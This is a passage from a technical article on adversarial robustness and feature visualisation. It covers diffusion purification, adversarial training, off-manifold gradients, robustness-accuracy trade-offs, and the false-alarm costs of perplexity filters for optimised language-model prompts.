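where ε is standard Gaussian noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. Suppose black is −1, white is 1 and a is 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32 per pixel value, while an adversarial change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 amounts to only 0.06. The noise hides the details of the adversarial change but leaves the main shapes visible, and the diffusion model fills in new details.

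The original evaluation of DiffPure reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under attack. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite three later evaluations that found accuracies of 46.84%, 45.83% and 16.8%. The 45.83% comes from *ADBM* (2024), which notes that calculating the gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. It argues that a reliable test is worth the heavy computation because a less demanding one can give a false sense of security.

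Randomness explains much of the disagreement. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the attacker prepares an image for one set of random numbers and the system uses another. Liu and Wei found that attacks prepared for two different sets pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.08. Averaging the gradient over many sets raised the correlation with the best attack to 0.17. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy under attack was 71.9% with fresh noise, 59.3% when the attack averaged over many sets, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same random numbers. On ImageNet, fixing the random numbers lowered accuracy under attack from 63.7% to 29.5%.

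An attacker who cannot know the noise in advance may do worse than the fixed-noise test suggests, and researchers still disagree about how to count this advantage for the defence. But in activation maximisation, the researcher runs the whole system and can fix the random numbers, so the lower figures from the fixed-noise test are the relevant ones.

Liu and Wei also found that purification moved altered images further from the originals rather than closer to them. The average distance from the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.80. When the noise is fixed, purification protects the classifier by making nearby images more alike. Images scattered within a distance of about 1.0 ended up within about 0.24 of their centre, though the centre itself had moved.

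The more noise the method adds, the stronger this compression becomes. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with fixed random numbers.

| Steps of added noise | Remaining size of a small random change | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 42% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |

For Gaussian data and added noise with a variance of 0.1, the best denoiser, given by the earlier formula, keeps 91% of a change in a direction where the data have a variance of 1 and removes the change entirely where they do not vary. Liu and Wei found that diffusion models also mostly shrink changes that lead off the manifold and largely preserve those along it. Purification should therefore remove much of what an unconstrained search adds, but not the on-manifold errors that Stutz and colleagues found.

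### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the network's weights so that small changes to real inputs have less effect. Its objective contains one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, and the expectation is over real images x with labels y. For each image in a batch, the inner step searches for the change δ, of size at most ε, that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. This method repeats the search whenever the network changes, unlike retraining on a fixed set of fooling images. Hein and colleagues wrote that, apart from methods with mathematical guarantees, it was the only defence they knew of that nobody had broken.

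In the earlier linear example, the target has a weight of 2 on the data direction s and 0.1 on each of 2,500 unused directions. If the target is a class score, an attacker who may change every coordinate by ε can lower it by 2ε + 250ε = 252ε. Setting the 2,500 small weights to zero would reduce this to 2ε without changing the score of any real input, so adversarial training pushes these weights towards zero. Plain gradient ascent on the resulting network then moves along s without a prior.

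This is a simplified version of what happens in image networks. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) recount in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the gradients of robust networks look meaningful to people. Santurkar and colleagues (2019) then used a robust classifier, trained only to label images, as a simple image generator by repeatedly following its gradient towards a chosen class.

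### Why robust networks have recognisable gradients

Srinivas and colleagues explain these gradients by off-manifold robustness, which means that a network's output changes less when an input moves off the manifold than when it moves along it. Let u be small random noise and u_off the part of it perpendicular to the manifold at x. They measure how much of the network's sensitivity is off-manifold by

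ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

For very small noise, f is nearly linear, and ρ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its component off the manifold. If ρ is low, the network's gradients therefore lie almost entirely along the manifold. In the linear example, ρ is the unused directions' share of the gain. If training shrinks the small weights from 0.1 to 0.001, it falls from 86% to less than 0.1%.

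The inner search of adversarial training does not distinguish between directions on and off the manifold, so it is not obvious why training should reduce one kind of sensitivity more than the other. Srinivas and colleagues illustrate their answer with a simpler method, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. This penalty splits into two parts:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇f along the manifold‖² + λ‖∇f off the manifold‖²

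The network needs some sensitivity to changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart. Reducing that sensitivity therefore makes the labels harder to fit, while reducing sensitivity to changes off the manifold does not.

To test this, the team trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and different strengths of regularisation. They estimated the directions of the manifold with an autoencoder and measured how much random changes on and off it altered the output. The results fell into three regimes:

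- With weak regularisation, networks were accurate but more sensitive off the manifold than along it.
- With moderate regularisation, off-manifold sensitivity fell below on-manifold sensitivity, which had hardly changed, and the networks remained accurate.
- With excessive regularisation, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

The gradients looked most meaningful at moderate robustness. The team measured this by comparing them with a diffusion model's estimate of the gradient of log p(x | y). The similarity rose with robustness, peaked and then fell, so more robustness is not always better for feature visualisation.

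Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. The measurements also depend on an autoencoder's approximation of the manifold. The theorem concerns very small changes to real images, whereas a search from noise starts far from any real image.

They also distinguish the parts of an image that help to identify its class from the rest, and prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier point only along these informative parts. In one experiment, they added a letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distraction, and a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. But a background that helps to predict the class also counts as informative. In the example of cows that always stand on grass, a robust network might therefore still produce a picture of grass, which would be faithful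 if the network used the grass.

### Searching from noise in a robust network

Adversarial training restricts the network's response to small changes around real images, but does not directly restrict its response far from them, where fooling examples lie. Salvatore and colleagues tested this by running gradient ascent from noise on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust networks gave recognisable images for only a few classes. In a network that resisted about 60% of attacks, these classes included dog and horse. On ImageNet, robust networks began to produce textures and parts of objects.

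Optimisation moved images further from the starting noise when the network was more robust. For the classes with the lowest-dimensional sets of accepted images, the average squared distance from the starting noise was about 600, compared with an average of 512 between two random images. For the least robust networks, it was close to zero. But even images from robust networks lacked the balance of coarse and fine detail found in photographs, so they could still benefit from a prior.

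These results are less encouraging than those of Santurkar and colleagues, perhaps partly because Salvatore and colleagues stopped each search at 90% confidence, which can leave much of the initial noise in the image. The difference suggests that robust networks often make recognisable images possible but do not guarantee them.

An image optimised for a network made robust by adversarial training shows what that network responds to. A researcher who wants to understand an ordinary network cannot simply study a robust one instead, because the ordinary network may depend on features that the robust one has learned to ignore.

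### The cost of robustness

Removing weights on unused directions doesn't reduce accuracy, but removing features that help with real data does. Suppose the correct label y is +1 or −1, and a classifier can use one strong feature with mean y and 100 weak features with mean 0.1y. All the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The best ordinary classifier adds the strong feature to a tenth of the sum of the weak ones. A robust classifier uses only the strong feature.

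| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Accuracy when an attacker can change each feature by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak features | 92% | 44% |
| Strong feature only | 84% | 79% |

The attacker can reverse the sign of every weak feature's average, from 0.1y to −0.1y, but can only reduce the strong feature from y to 0.8y. Dropping the weak features therefore makes the classifier much more robust, but lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs by eight percentage points. The weak features are non-robust in the sense defined by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues.

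Real networks show a similar loss of accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues studied an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that classified 63.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while their GoogLeNet, an older network, classified 69.1% correctly. Robust networks are also less confident. Salvatore and colleagues note that ordinary networks often reach at least 95% confidence on CIFAR-10 images, while robust ones typically reach 60% to 70%.

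The gain in robustness is nevertheless large. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the same study classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. A 2023 design reached 71.07% under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. This may not be the current record, since the study, published in March 2026, also included a network from 2024. Accuracy figures under attack are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them.

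They also apply to only one kind of change. Xiao and colleagues' comparison showed that a network resistant to small pixel changes may do badly when the search runs through a generator.

### Perplexity filters for prompts

For language models, the simplest way to reject unrealistic inputs is a perplexity filter. A language model calculates each prompt's perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to the model, and the system rejects prompts above a chosen limit. This catches much of the gibberish that an unconstrained search produces, but it also rejects some legitimate text that the model finds surprising.

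Thompson and colleagues report an average cross-entropy of 3.7 for real 12-token passages, with a standard deviation of 1.1. These figures allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. If the values are normally distributed, a filter's false alarms depend on its limit as follows. The last column refers to the prompts optimised for the word "dog".

| Limit on cross-entropy | Equivalent perplexity | Real passages rejected | Optimised prompts rejected |
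|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 403 | 1.8% | The garbled prompt with a perplexity of 6,718 |
| 5 | 148 | 11.9% | Also "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" (208) |

Even the stricter limit would accept the prompt ending in "startle your", which has a perplexity of 91. A false alarm rate of 1.8% can also be a serious problem when optimised prompts are rare. If 100 out of a million prompts were optimised, the filter would reject about 18,000 ordinary prompts along with at most 100 optimised ones. Longer prompts should cause fewer false alarms, because their average cross-entropy varies less.

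False alarms would also affect some users more than others. Program code, lists of part numbers, spelling mistakes and languages that are rare in the training data can have high perplexity. A strict filter might remove the misspelling "exmaple", a realistic input that reveals something about the "example" neuron. It would probably also remove Duan and colleagues' unreadable strings, which models could often interpret.

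In the EPO experiments described earlier, which searched for fluency and activation together, a perplexity limit reduced the highest activation almost entirely for one neuron but only slightly for another, so a filter's value depends heavily on the target. Within the generous limits of *ContextBench*, optimised prompts still activated most latents more strongly than real examples did. A filter can therefore exclude the most obvious gibberish without excluding unusually strong activations.

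Salvatore and colleagues suspect that an enormous number of nonsensical texts can lead a language model to predict any given next token, a problem like the one they measured in image classifiers. They suggest extending their method to language, but have not yet measured how many such texts exist or how many would pass a perplexity filter.
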